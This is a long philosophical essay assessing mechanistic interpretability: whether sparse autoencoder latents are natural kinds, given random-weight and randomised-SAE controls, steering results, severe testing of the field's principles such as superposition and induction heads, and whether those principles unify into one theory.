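Good descriptions would be weak evidence of real units if a network that had learned nothing also produced them. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of the same models with random weights. A language model described 100 latents from each SAE, then used the descriptions to judge whether the right tokens were marked in other texts. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. They fell to near chance only when the researchers replaced each token's embedding with fresh noise at every occurrence.

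One explanation Heap and colleagues consider is that language itself has the structure SAEs are designed to find, since most words and topics are absent from most texts, and that a random network preserves this structure. A latent for a single word can then be easy to describe even though the network has learned nothing about the word. Consistent with this, latents from random networks responded to one or a few tokens at every layer. In trained networks, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if they represented more abstract properties.

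Several results limit what follows from this control. Heap and colleagues note that earlier research found clear differences between trained and random networks, both in models that play chess and in one-layer language models. In *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for SAEs, latents from a trained Pythia 1B did much better than latents from the untrained model on most measures that use labelled concepts. The untrained model's latents did better on one measure, however, and the comparison is difficult because even ordinary probes are less accurate on untrained networks. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) also reports that scores on some SAEBench measures get worse as an SAE trains.

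Combining two of the tests gives a better reply. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that latents from a GPT-2 with random weights also had descriptions that predicted well, but that these latents did not recur when researchers trained the SAE again. Recurrence therefore separated the trained network from the random one, which interpretability alone did not do. Searches that do not use SAEs give similar evidence. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looked for 175 properties in the raw coordinates of untrained networks and found none in two networks and 11 in a third.

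Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the SAE instead of the network. They fixed its encoder or its decoder directions at random values, or kept the decoder directions at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to their random starting points. On Gemma 2 2B, these constrained SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for ordinary SAEs. For identifying concepts with a few latents, they scored 0.69, against 0.72 for ordinary SAEs.

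The mildest of these constraints still leaves much room for learning. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its random starting direction can have a cosine of 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to the starting one, and in a space with thousands of dimensions, almost every feature is nearly perpendicular to a random vector. Even so, if a dictionary with random parts scores nearly as well as a fully trained one, a high score is poor evidence that the trained dictionary has found the network's own units.

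### Causal role

On Khalidi's account, causes distinguish a kind from a mere cluster, so this test should count most. Researchers usually apply it by steering. When Ronge and colleagues strengthened the best-behaved coffee latent in Llama 3.1, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with "coffee" instead of "a margarita". Weakening it removed coffee from an answer about Swedish breakfasts. Strengthening a latent for regret made the model write a sad story about the best thing that had ever happened to it.

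Other steering attempts did not work as intended. After "My favorite sport is", the unmodified model named baseball. With the tennis latent at a strength of 1, it named soccer, and it discussed tennis only at a strength of 2. Steering worked best in the middle layers. In early layers it tended to make the output chaotic, and in late layers it had little effect. Ronge and colleagues relied mostly on single examples, so their results show that steering can fail but not how often.

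A natural kind needs effects that are predictable once the conditions are known, so a latent can qualify even if its effects depend on layer and strength. Beryllium's rigidity is likewise real, although it holds only within certain temperatures. The "coff" latent meets this standard fairly well. When the researchers suppressed it, the model wrote "casket" where it had written "coffin". This effect matches the words that activate the latent, although the latent's automatically generated description is wrong.

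Successful steering still does not single out one set of units. Korznikov and colleagues tested targeted edits to a model's output, and SAEs with random parts scored 0.73 while ordinary ones scored 0.72. Any direction that overlaps with the one the network uses will have some of the same effect. A latent would be better supported if it had a specific effect that its neighbours lack, as the latent for base64 digits does.

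### Units, summaries or families

One response to this evidence is that SAEs discover real units, but imperfectly. This is plausible for frequent latents with distinctive causal effects, which recur across runs. The other latents may be unstable because of flaws in the SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, with frequencies as uneven as those in real networks. Three of four types of SAE recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features, even though they explained 71 percent of the variance. This response defends the existence of features, but it gives little reason to believe that any particular latent an SAE finds is one of them.

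Paulo and Belrose conclude instead that latents are a pragmatically useful way to divide up activation space. Williams and colleagues defend this attitude more generally. Biologists describe organs, cells and molecules without asking which level is the true one, and the best decomposition of a network may likewise depend on whether researchers want to control its output, understand how it generalises or detect deception. Williams and colleagues think researchers should judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention.

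But a category that is useful for a purpose can also be real. Khalidi points out that people can find real groupings because they are looking for them. He also discusses the argument that it would be a miracle if scientific categories worked so well without corresponding to anything. That argument usually favours realism, but it gives little support to realism about latents as long as dictionaries with random parts do about as well as fully trained ones on the standard measures.

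The remaining option is that the kinds are real but larger than single latents. Suppose one SAE covers a four-dimensional subspace with the directions (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1). A second SAE covers it with ½(1, 1, 1, 1), ½(1, 1, −1, −1), ½(1, −1, 1, −1) and ½(1, −1, −1, 1). Every cosine between the two sets is ½ or −½, so the SAEs share no latents by Paulo and Belrose's standard, even though they cover exactly the same subspace. The five coffee latents and the circle of months also suggest that a family of latents may be a better unit than a single latent.

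Some evidence suggests that groups of latents are more stable than single latents. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) used whole SAEs to map a model's activations and got nearly identical results from three random starting points, although the individual latents differed. Part of this agreement is expected, because all three SAEs learned to reconstruct the same activations. Subspaces can also agree trivially, since the thousands of latents in a dictionary together span the whole activation space. The claim that groups are stable becomes testable if someone picks a small family of latents in one SAE and predicts that a family in another will span the same few dimensions much more closely than chance would allow. The view that groups are the natural kinds fits the unstable latents best, while the most frequent latents may be kinds individually.

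### Several grains at once

A dictionary's size determines how finely it divides a subject. Among Anthropic's SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet, the one with one million latents had a single latent for San Francisco, the one with four million had two, and the one with 34 million had eleven. If only one of these divisions could be right, we could not tell which from anything about the network.

Examples from chemistry suggest that natural kinds can exist at several levels of detail. Uranium is a kind, but so are its isotopes uranium-235 and uranium-238, and so are broader groups of elements such as the noble gases. Kinds can also cut across one another, as when biologists classify the same animals by species and by whether they are active at night. Khalidi argues that there can be many kinds and all of them can be real. So the fact that larger dictionaries give finer latents does not by itself count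 against realism.

The comparison with isotopes holds only if the latents differ in their effects, as isotopes do. Uranium-235, for example, can sustain a nuclear chain reaction, but uranium-238 cannot. The base64 latents pass this test, and the five coffee latents so far do not. Absorption also counts against the comparison, because a general latent stops responding to a case that has its own latent, whereas uranium-235 was still uranium after chemists named it.

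Dependence on the random seed is harder to reconcile with realism than dependence on size. Two SAEs of the same size trained with different seeds often learn different latents, whereas chemists who separate isotopes with the same equipment get the same isotopes. The differences between SAEs also increase as their dictionaries grow. If larger dictionaries resolved finer kinds, we would expect their latents to become easier to reproduce once there were enough to cover all the kinds, given enough data and training. Paulo and Belrose saw no sign of this up to 131,000 latents, though the SAEs may have been far too small to reach that point.

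## Which principles hold by construction and which make risky predictions

Before comparing the evidence for the general claims of mechanistic interpretability, we need to identify which of them can be tested. The claim that autoencoders uncover a fixed set of features can be, and there is evidence against it, since two autoencoders trained on the same data can share fewer than half of their latents. No experiment could count against the claim that the residual stream is a sum, because that follows from how engineers build transformers.

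### Five kinds of claim

Some claims are architectural identities. The residual stream equals the embedding plus all layer outputs, for instance, whatever the weights are.

Others look like findings but are choices about how to describe the model. Angles between word vectors at the last layer partly depend on such choices, and *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* gives a similar example from attention. Multiplying the query matrix by an invertible matrix, and the key matrix by the inverse of that matrix's transpose, leaves all attention scores the same but can change the angles between keys. The function that the model computes therefore doesn't determine the angle between two keys. Many current models encode positions by rotating queries and keys, which reduces this freedom but doesn't remove it.

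An existence claim is a claim that something occurs at least once, for example that some attention heads perform induction or that networks represent some features as directions. One good example proves such a claim, but failed searches can't refute it, however many there are.

Generalisations about trained networks are riskier. They include the claims that transformers with two or more layers form induction heads abruptly and that language models represent more features than they have dimensions. A counterexample can refute such a claim if its proponents have specified which networks the claim covers.

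Quantitative laws, such as the formula for when induction heads form, make the riskiest predictions because they can be wrong even when the trend they describe is right.

### Slogans that combine several kinds

"The residual stream is a communication channel" combines a mathematical identity with an empirical claim. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) makes it easy to separate the two. The virtual weights between neurons in different layers follow from algebra, so even untrained models have them. Random directions are almost never exactly perpendicular, so nearly every neuron in an untrained transformer has a faint connection to every neuron in later layers.

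The map therefore counts two components as connected only if they are aligned far beyond chance. Which pairs meet this condition depends on training, so the map is an empirical result. It shows which channels the weights allow. How much the model uses those channels on real text is a further empirical question, which researchers need activations and interventions to answer.

The phrase "refusal direction" also covers more than one claim. As *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* points out, Arditi and others used the same vector in two ways. They added it to the activations, where its length matters, and they removed the activations' component along it, where only the vector's line matters. Both interventions worked, but adding the vector supports a claim about a shift of a certain size, while removing the component supports the claim that the model depends on that line.

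Superposition combines a theorem with an empirical claim. The theorem, which holds for any vectors, is that more than m directions in m dimensions cannot all be at right angles to each other. The empirical claim is that a trained layer represents more than m features, and Shi and colleagues found no count that establishes this.

### Questions that separate them

Four questions help to work out what kind of claim one is dealing with:

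- **Would it hold with random weights?** If so, it is an identity or a general fact about large spaces. In *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025), researchers drew pairs of small random subspaces in a space the size of a residual stream with about 4,000 dimensions. The average angle between them was 88.7 degrees. Finding two nearly perpendicular subspaces in a model is therefore no evidence that training separated them.
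- **Would it survive a rewriting of the weights that leaves the outputs unchanged?** The angle between two keys would not, so it belongs to the description.
- **Could another training run make it false?** If so, it is an empirical claim, and a single run can establish it only for that run. The position of a model's strongest induction head may differ between runs, while the existence of such heads in ordinary two-layer language models has held up across many.
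- **Does the tool assume it?** A sparse autoencoder gives each latent a single direction, so the fact that its latents have directions is no evidence about the network.

### Popper's requirement and severe tests

The philosopher Karl Popper held that a scientific hypothesis must be falsifiable, meaning that it must rule out some possible observations. Lee and colleagues apply this requirement to the linear representation hypothesis. The requirement excludes claims compatible with any result, but a claim can meet it and still face only easy tests.

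Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, argues that a result is good evidence for a claim only if the test would very probably have gone differently had the claim been false. She calls such a test severe. Suppose someone claims that a model keeps two kinds of information apart and predicts an angle of at least 80 degrees between the corresponding subspaces. The claim is falsifiable, since the angle could be 40 degrees. But the test is not severe, because random subspaces would almost always pass it too.

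Some statistical tests of linear representation have the same weakness. Lee and colleagues report that Reizinger and others tested whether linear decoders could predict properties such as an object's size from image classifiers significantly better than chance. But a decoder can beat chance even when the network uses a non-linear code. In some layers of Othello-GPT, for example, linear probes for black and white did better than chance, although the network does not represent disc colour linearly.

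How severe a test is also depends on the rival view. A test may be able to expose one kind of error but not another, so judging its severity requires knowing what each competing view would have predicted.

### The predictions compared

The table applies these standards to the most specific prediction of each principle that researchers have tested.

| Principle | Prediction | Stated before the result? | What a rival view would expect | Outcome |
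| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shared residual stream | Heads that work together communicate through channels of one or two dimensions | In outline: Elhage and colleagues suggested separate subspaces in 2021 | Signals spread over all 64 dimensions available to a head | Merullo and colleagues found such channels for queries and values, but not for keys |
| Linear representation | Linear probes can read the board from Othello-GPT | Informally, according to a second-hand report | A non-linear code for the board | Failed for black and white, succeeded for "mine" and "yours" |
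| Superposition | The part of the loss that depends on width m falls as 1/m | No, much of the scaling data was already public | An exponent near 0 if models represent only the most common tokens, but also 1 if independent errors average out | Exponents of 0.91 and 0.88 |
| Induction heads | One-layer models with smeared keys go through the phase change | Yes, according to the paper that reports the result | No change if the cause is learning to combine layers | The change occurred |
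| Feature splitting | Growing dictionaries converge on one set of features | Yes, as a conjecture in 2023 | Continued splitting, with different latents in each run | No convergence in dictionaries of up to 131,072 latents |

The smeared-key experiment is the most severe of these tests because it could have supported a rival explanation that Olsson and colleagues had considered. In that explanation, the phase change happens when a model learns to combine its layers, which a one-layer model cannot do. Even so, they rated this evidence as medium for small models and weak for large ones, and concluded only that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for a large gain in in-context learning.

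Their paper also compares a model's predictions before and after the phase change on the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter novel. After the change, the model was worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. A general improvement in the use of context would not obviously make predictions worse specifically where copying misleads. But the comparison covered only one passage, and the researchers described it as anecdotal.

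The 1/m result is a severe test against only one rival explanation. The measured exponent of 0.91 is far from the value near 0 expected of models that represent only the most common tokens, provided that tokens are the right features to count. But if the real cause were independent errors that average out, the test would not have revealed it.

The linear probe results are difficult to judge because nobody had specified beforehand which disc labels would count. The search for narrow channels had a clearer criterion. It failed for keys, which matters because induction heads rely on that link.

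The prediction about dictionaries was stated early, and the results so far go against it. But Bricken and colleagues conjectured only that a dictionary of unlimited size would find the ideal set of features, which no finite dictionary can refute. The conjecture would become testable if its defenders named a size at which separately trained dictionaries should begin to agree more.

### Laws fitted after the fact

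A result can support a theory even if people knew it beforehand. In 1859 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newtonian gravity predicts. In 1915 Einstein derived the missing 43 arcseconds per century from general relativity, which had no adjustable number he could have tuned to get them. The calculation could have come out wrong, so it tested the theory even though the discrepancy was already known.

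Liu and colleagues derived the exponent in the 1/m law from the geometry of overlapping vectors. They then left it free when they fitted the losses of language models, so the fit could have given 0.5 or 2 instead of the predicted 1. By contrast, the exponents in the formula for the formation of induction heads came from the same models that it describes, and there is no basis outside those models for predicting their values.

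But Liu and colleagues chose the form of their equation after plotting loss against 1/m and seeing roughly straight lines with similar slopes and different intercepts. They then settled on one slope and one exponent for all models, with a separate constant for each combination of model family and text.

The constants matter because they can hide differences in the exponent. Suppose the true loss at width m, in thousands, is 1/m + 2. For m = 1, 2 and 4, the losses are 3, 2.5 and 2.25. The formula 1.5/√m + 1.5 has an exponent of only one half, but it gives 3, 2.56 and 2.25, which differs by just 0.06 at the middle width. GPT-2 contributed only four models, too few to estimate the exponent well on their own. Requiring all families to share the slope and the exponent makes the estimate much more precise, but the researchers chose that requirement based on the plots.

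With their toy models, they also chose to fit only the part of each curve that looked straight. For two of the three frequency distributions under strong superposition, this meant leaving out the two smallest of eight widths. They reported this openly, but being able to choose where the fit starts makes a straight line less surprising.

In one of their own checks, the exponent of 1 that follows from the geometry held up better than a rule they had fitted to data. Under that rule, steeply falling feature frequencies, proportional to 1/i^α, raise the exponent to about 2(α − 1). They had fitted it to models with 1,000 features and widths from 10 to 100. When they trained models with widths from 50 to 150, the exponent stayed near 1 for fairly even frequencies but fell short of 2(α − 1) for α above 1.5. Their explanation of the rule implied that the exponent should be close to 1 there too at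 these widths, but it still rose somewhat with α.

Liu and colleagues also made testable predictions. They expect the layers' processing to matter more above about 70 billion parameters, because models that large grow mainly in depth. They named this limit in advance, so they could fairly appeal to it if the width law failed above that size.

They also suggest that training methods that encourage superposition could let smaller models match larger ones. Someone who regards interference as mainly harmful would expect the opposite. They cite nGPT, an architecture that keeps weight vectors at length one and trains faster. However, they interpreted this result after it was known, and nGPT also constrains the model's hidden states. A stricter test would train models of the same width with different amounts of superposition and predict beforehand how their losses will differ.

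### Instruments that assume the claim

Research on linear representations risks mistaking a limit of its methods for a fact about models. The physicist Arthur Eddington illustrated this kind of error with a scientist who fishes with a net of two-inch mesh and concludes that no sea creature is shorter than two inches. Lee and colleagues list 38 papers that use the linear representation hypothesis to justify a method, such as linear probes, sparse autoencoders or steering vectors. They also list eleven that report supporting examples and six that report counterexamples. They note that if nobody tries a non-linear alternative, we can't rule out that it would have worked better.

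A restricted tool is not necessarily biased, though. A linear probe can detect only linear representations, but it can also fail to find them, as it did for black and white discs. In 2019, Hewitt and Manning used a linear probe to recover distances in the grammatical trees of sentences, and the restriction to linear maps made their test more severe. According to Lee and colleagues, they restricted the probe to keep it from learning to parse sentences itself, not to support a hypothesis about linearity.

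Sparse autoencoders cannot fail in the same way, because they return single directions for any activations. A high reconstruction error would be a warning, but a larger dictionary can often reduce it even when the assumption is wrong. Joshi and colleagues therefore conclude that an autoencoder's success supports only the claim that it has found a sparse set of directions that reconstructs the training data well. That success does not establish that these directions correspond to a unique set of concepts.

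The reconstruction error depends on the choice of coordinates. Stretching one coordinate of the activation space by a factor of ten makes errors along it count a hundred times as much. For queries and keys, the model's function does not fix the scale of the coordinates, so an autoencoder trained on them would partly reflect an arbitrary choice of scale. Rewriting queries and keys in different coordinates does not affect the residual stream, so it creates no such problem there.

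The data can contain assumptions too. Joshi and colleagues discuss autoencoders trained on pairs of texts that differ in a few concepts. Under certain conditions, these autoencoders provably recover the concepts that vary. But if sentiment and topic always change together in the pairs, the method can't separate them.

One remedy is to test the method on a case where the claim is known to be false. Autoencoders do badly on this test because they split even artificial circles into latents with one direction each. Interventions on linear subspaces do better because they failed, as they should have, in the smallest recurrent networks, which stored sequences by magnitude.

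## Whether the principles form one theory

Even if each general claim passed its own tests, the set could still be a list of separate facts. Whether the claims form a theory depends on how they are connected, and philosophers have proposed two ways to measure this.

### Fewer facts or fewer arguments

In *Explanation and Scientific Understanding*, Friedman (1974) argued that science improves understanding by reducing the number of independent phenomena that people have to accept without explanation. His main example is the kinetic theory of gases. Gases approximately obey the Boyle-Charles law, which relates pressure, volume and temperature. They also obey Graham's law, which gives their rate of diffusion, and have particular heat capacities. The kinetic theory derives these three facts from the single fact that molecules obey the laws of mechanics.

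Counting facts is hard because anyone can join four laws with "and" and call the result one law. Friedman counts a statement as several if it splits into independently acceptable parts, which roughly means that one can have sufficient grounds for accepting any one part without having sufficient grounds for accepting the whole. Measurements of pressure can support the Boyle-Charles law without supporting Graham's law, so the conjunction of the two still counts as two laws and explains neither.

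Friedman also distinguishes understanding from prediction. A falling barometer gives people good reason to expect a storm, but it doesn't explain the storm. The formula for when induction heads form has a similar weakness, because it doesn't explain why its exponents have the values they do.

Friedman's way of counting ran into technical difficulties, so Kitcher, in *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World* (1989), counted patterns of argument instead. A pattern is an argument with blanks and instructions for filling them. For example, a premise might be "organisms with two copies of A develop P", with instructions to replace A with the name of a gene variant and P with the name of a trait. A set of patterns unifies more if it yields more conclusions, contains fewer patterns, and has patterns that are more stringent, meaning harder to satisfy. Without the stringency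 requirement, the single pattern "α, therefore α" could be used to derive every accepted statement and would count as unifying all of science.

### Which principles follow from which

The five general claims of mechanistic interpretability are still close to five separate facts by Friedman's test, because evidence for one claim can leave another unsupported. For example, the experiment with smeared keys supports the claim about induction heads but not superposition, and steering a model along a direction supports linear representation but is no evidence about how autoencoders split latents.

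There are some connections, however. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, relied on the longest chain of them when they trained sparse autoencoders on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. They started from linear representation and added superposition, which presupposes it. "If one believes these hypotheses", they wrote, the natural approach is dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes sparse autoencoders. Each step in the chain needs a further assumption:

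| Link | Kind of connection | What has to be added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Residual stream to linear representation | Compatible | A reason for training to prefer codes that later layers can read with one dot product |
| Residual stream to induction heads | Partly derived | Two attention layers, text with reliable repetition, and training that finds the circuit |
| Linear representation to superposition | Presupposed by superposition | More useful features than dimensions, and features that are rarely active together or are correlated |
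| Superposition to sparse autoencoders | Motivates the method | A penalty that favours the network's own directions |
| Superposition to feature splitting | Compatible | Pressure for sparsity, finer features or curved features |
| Superposition to induction heads | None known | |

A model with a residual stream need not use linear representations, because a sum of vectors can also carry a code that depends on magnitude, like the one in the smallest recurrent networks.

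Induction heads depend more directly on the residual stream, because their two layers communicate through it. But they do not need superposition. Muşat and colleagues derived when induction heads form in a simplified transformer whose input vectors were all at right angles to one another.

Feature splitting does not need superposition either. In the simplest example of absorption, an autoencoder merges two features even though their directions are perpendicular and there is plenty of room for both. How much a dictionary splits features also depends on how its designers measure simplicity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, report that earlier work avoided undesired splitting by minimising description length in bits instead of the number of active latents. Identifying one latent takes 10 bits in a dictionary of 1,024 and 20 bits in a dictionary of about a million. A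 limit on the number of active latents ignores this difference, so it makes descriptions that use large dictionaries seem simpler than they are.

The principles form two short chains. One leads from the residual stream to induction heads, and the other from linear representation through superposition to sparse autoencoders. Both concern the same vectors, but no result in one has yet replaced an assumption in the other.

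### What superposition explains besides polysemantic neurons

Superposition is the best candidate for unification, because several effects follow from the overlap between directions. Suppose a layer stores n features with values x₁, x₂, … along unit vectors w₁, w₂, … in m dimensions, and a later layer reads feature i by taking the dot product with wᵢ. The result is

xᵢ + the sum of (wᵢ·wⱼ)xⱼ over all other features j.

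The dot products wᵢ·wⱼ have three consequences:

- **Errors:** if only feature j is active, with value 1, the reading for feature i is wrong by wᵢ·wⱼ. For random directions the average square of this error is 1/m, which is the basis of the predicted relation between a model's width and its loss.
- **Useless connections:** if the later layer should simply copy each feature, the connection from feature j to output i has the weight wᵢ·wⱼ instead of zero.
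- **Vulnerability:** an attacker who can change the features by a vector of length ε can shift the reading for feature i by up to ε times the square root of 1 + Σ(wᵢ·wⱼ)². For random directions this is about ε·√(1 + (n − 1)/m). With 400 features in 100 dimensions, the attacker can do about 2.2 times as much damage as with perpendicular directions.

If neurons are polysemantic only because the features, though perpendicular to each other, do not line up with the neurons, every wᵢ·wⱼ is zero and all three effects disappear. Superposition therefore explains more than polysemanticity, at least in this simple setting. It also unifies the three effects in Friedman's sense, since one fact about the directions replaces three.

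It is less certain that the same fact explains all these effects in language models, where each has rival explanations. The studies also counted different things as features: tokens in the work on loss, autoencoder latents in the work on connections in language models, and artificial inputs in the work on vulnerability. A proper test would measure the overlaps in one layer of one model and use those measurements to predict all three effects.

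### One word for several things

The word "feature" makes the principles look more unified than they are. In the toy models, a feature is an entry in the input list. In the linear representation hypothesis, it is a property such as gender. Templeton and colleagues use the word for the units of their autoencoders, and their largest autoencoder has about 34 million features because they chose that number of units. About 65 percent of these units (22 million) were never active in a sample of ten million tokens. The 34 million figure therefore does not estimate how many properties Claude represents.

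A more general definition of features doesn't connect the principles either. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's companion paper, *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), treats features as the relevant variables in a network's computation, which researchers must posit and discover much as physicists discovered subatomic particles. It adds that autoencoders assume one particular way of representing these variables, which the general definition doesn't require. One can therefore accept that networks have features but reject both linear representation and superposition.

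Kitcher's account helps to separate real unity from a shared vocabulary. Many explanations in the field follow this pattern:

1. The input has property F.
2. Inputs with property F add a vector along direction d to the activations of a certain layer.
3. A later component reads direction d and raises the score of output y.
4. The model is therefore more likely to produce y.

Suppose the instructions require F to be a property others can check in the input, and d to come from the model's activations rather than from the output the argument should explain. The pattern then covers both the discs in Othello-GPT and the Golden Gate Bridge direction in Claude 3 Sonnet. Deriving such different behaviours from one stringent pattern is an achievement, although researchers have rarely worked out step 3 in full.

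If d may also be a plane, a curve or the length of a vector, and F may be whatever a researcher recognises in the data afterwards, the same four lines fit almost any finding. The pattern then yields more conclusions but is much less stringent. Kitcher gives no general formula for weighing stringency against the number of conclusions. But a pattern that would have fitted the opposite result equally well does not unify anything, so researchers should state the instructions before they look for the feature.

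### Superposition and the explanatory virtues

Unity is only one reason to prefer an explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi mention two studies of the same algorithmic task that proposed contradictory mechanisms for the same model, though both explanations seemed valid. To help with such cases, they collected criteria from four philosophical accounts of explanation. They regard falsifiability and a causal mechanism as essential. Among explanations that have both, they give most weight to simplicity, being hard to vary, and fruitfulness. They use the criteria to rate methods such as sparse autoencoders, but one can apply the same criteria to superposition.

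Superposition specifies a mechanism, in which features interfere with one another because their directions overlap. It is falsifiable in a toy model, where researchers can compare the number of stored features with the number of dimensions. In a language model, it is falsifiable only after researchers define what counts as a feature.

How simple an explanation is depends on how simplicity is measured. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish the number of entities an explanation posits, the length of its description, and the length of the shortest program that generates it. Superposition does well on description length because it can be stated in one sentence, but badly on the number of entities because it posits an unknown and possibly enormous number of features. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider it an open question which measure interpretability should use.

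An explanation is hard to vary if every small change makes it fit the data less well or makes it more complicated. Formally, it is at a local maximum of

log P(data | E) − k(E),

where E is the explanation and k(E) its complexity. In the toy model with two features, superposition does well by this standard. Once the arrangements, the activation function and the loss are fixed, the threshold of 4/7 follows, and nobody can move it to fit a different result. In a language model, the number of features, their frequencies and their overlaps are all unknown, so one can adjust them to fit almost any amount of polysemanticity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi have a similar worry about sparse autoencoders. Researchers often enlarge the dictionary or allow more active latents without a clear justification, and some latents hardly affect the model's output, which makes them free parameters.

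An explanation is fruitful if it succeeds with data that were not available when someone devised it. Superposition does fairly well by this standard, since it led researchers to try sparse autoencoders, which found many latents that were easier to describe than neurons. However, dictionaries with random parts do almost as well on some of the same measures, which makes this success less impressive.

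The framework also includes a formula for how well an explanation connects different findings, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi call co-explanation:

log [P(x₁, x₂, … | E) / (P(x₁ | E) · P(x₂ | E) · …)].

Suppose that, under superposition, the probability of finding useless connections is 0.5 and the probability of finding high vulnerability is also 0.5, because superposition doesn't determine how much the directions overlap. A large overlap would produce both, so the probability of finding them together might be 0.4. The score is then log(0.4/0.25), or about 0.47. If each finding were instead explained by its own unrelated assumption, the joint probability would be 0.25 and the score would be zero.

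A low score is poor evidence that a theory fails to unify, because the formula also gives zero when a theory makes each finding certain and all the probabilities are 1. The kinetic theory of gases, Friedman's example of a unifying theory, would score zero for the laws it strictly implies, and only its accuracy and simplicity could count in its favor.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi think that, of the methods they examined, compact proofs come closest to meeting their criteria. In this method, researchers use an explanation of a model to prove that its accuracy on a task cannot fall below a certain level. A better explanation raises the guaranteed level or shortens the proof. But nobody yet knows how to obtain informative guarantees for much larger models, in which superposition adds noise. If a theory of superposition described that noise well enough to shorten such a proof, this would be better evidence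 for the theory than another example of a polysemantic neuron.

### Deriving the principles from training

The connections between the principles might lie in how networks learn. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that a mathematical theory of training, which they call learning mechanics, is emerging. They compare it to physics, and mechanistic interpretability to biology. They say interpretability is still "largely a qualitative science" that relies more on human judgement than on compact mathematical principles. They consider this natural because meaningful functions are hard to express in mathematics. For example, nobody can write down a formula that distinguishes dogs from cats by their pixels.

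Simon and colleagues list four assumptions of interpretability that learning mechanics should make precise, and should challenge where necessary:

- Features correspond to directions.
- Features and circuits are located in particular parts of a network.
- Each of them matters for only a small fraction of inputs.
- Complex computations are built from simpler ones.

They hope to find out when these assumptions hold and in what sense they follow from the training process and the statistics of the data. If all four followed from the same facts about training, the principles would become one theory by Friedman's standard.

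A result about learning rates, which set the size of training steps, illustrates what such a theory can provide. In the standard set-up, the best learning rate falls as a network gets wider, so engineers have to search for it again at every width. Researchers analysed infinitely wide networks and worked out how to scale the initial weights and learning rates with width. Under these rules the best learning rate hardly changes, so engineers can find it on a narrow model and reuse it on a wide one. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that the theory concerns the limit of infinite width and doesn't fully explain why the method works so well at practical widths.

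Researchers have also partly derived three of the general claims about interpretability: linear representation in the last layer, superposition in toy models, and the time induction heads take to form.

These results do not fit together as they stand, because their assumptions conflict. The derivation for induction heads requires input vectors at right angles, but in superposition the vectors overlap. The basic calculation for superposition assumes that features occur independently, while induction heads depend on text in which some tokens reliably follow others. A unified derivation would have to start from one description of text and one network, and show that the same training process produces directions, overlaps and induction heads.

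Simon and colleagues do not claim to have such a derivation. Their ten open problems include formally defining "feature" and calculating the exponents of scaling laws in advance. They say no existing theory can reliably calculate these exponents in realistic settings. Their title is therefore a forecast. The successes they describe make it credible for simple quantities such as learning rates and losses, but less so for the meaning of individual features.

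### Ambitious and pragmatic camps

Researchers disagree about how much the lack of a theory matters. According to Simon and colleagues, mechanistic interpretability has recently split into an ambitious camp, which hopes for a full explanatory theory, and a pragmatic camp, which mostly wants interventions for particular cases. Google DeepMind set out a pragmatic programme in late 2025.

From a pragmatic point of view, the principles do not have to be connected or even generally true. A probe that detects a dangerous request is useful if it works on the requests that matter, whether or not the network represents everything else linearly. But without a theory, the probe's designers cannot predict which new models or kinds of request it will fail on, so they have to test every case.

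Anthropic, whose researchers developed several of the principles, has taken a position between the camps. It has described features and superposition as useful in practice but little tested. Templeton and colleagues likewise presented their method conditionally, as the natural choice for anyone who already believed the hypotheses, and acknowledged that they had no rigorous way to check whether their latents faithfully captured the model's computations.

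Others think the field lacks a good paradigm, the philosopher Thomas Kuhn's term for a framework that defines which problems researchers should work on and what counts as a solution. Williams and colleagues note that people often call the field "pre-paradigmatic". The algebra of the residual stream comes closest to a paradigm, because it is exact and covers a wide range of transformers. But it is too low-level for many of the questions people care about, just as a biologist could not work out what an animal is trying to do from a complete list of its chemical reactions. The linear representation hypothesis is at a more useful level, but researchers often invoke it only after they have found something linear.

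Ayonrinde and Jaburi share part of this concern. They wonder whether cataloguing all of a model's features differs much from naming every species of beetle in an ecosystem without learning how the species evolved or interact. They want the field to look for general laws, since sciences with testable laws have tended to progress faster. However, they concede that a field can have a paradigm without such laws. Biology, for example, explains a great deal through mechanisms that have many exceptions, so the lack of universal laws is not a decisive objection.

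Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) are more sceptical and accuse the field of reductionism, the attempt to understand a complex system through its smallest parts. Williams and colleagues reply that mechanisms exist at many levels. A neuron's firing can be one step in a larger mechanism and also have its own mechanism, the opening and closing of ion channels, and neither level is more real than the other. This is a good defence of mechanistic explanation in general but a weaker one of the five principles, because they mostly concern directions, latents and individual heads. None of them yet explains how such parts combine into something like a plan or a goal.

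### A research programme

The philosopher Imre Lakatos held that scientists work within research programmes, which fall between a finished theory and a mere heuristic. A programme has a hard core of assumptions that its members keep when an experiment goes wrong, and a protective belt of further assumptions that they revise instead.

Newtonian astronomy is a standard example. When Uranus did not move as expected, Le Verrier kept Newton's laws and assumed that an unknown planet was pulling on it. In 1846 astronomers found Neptune close to where he had calculated. He later proposed a planet nearer the Sun to explain the shift in Mercury's orbit, but no such planet exists. Both revisions left the hard core, Newton's laws, unchanged and led to a new prediction, but only the prediction of Neptune succeeded.

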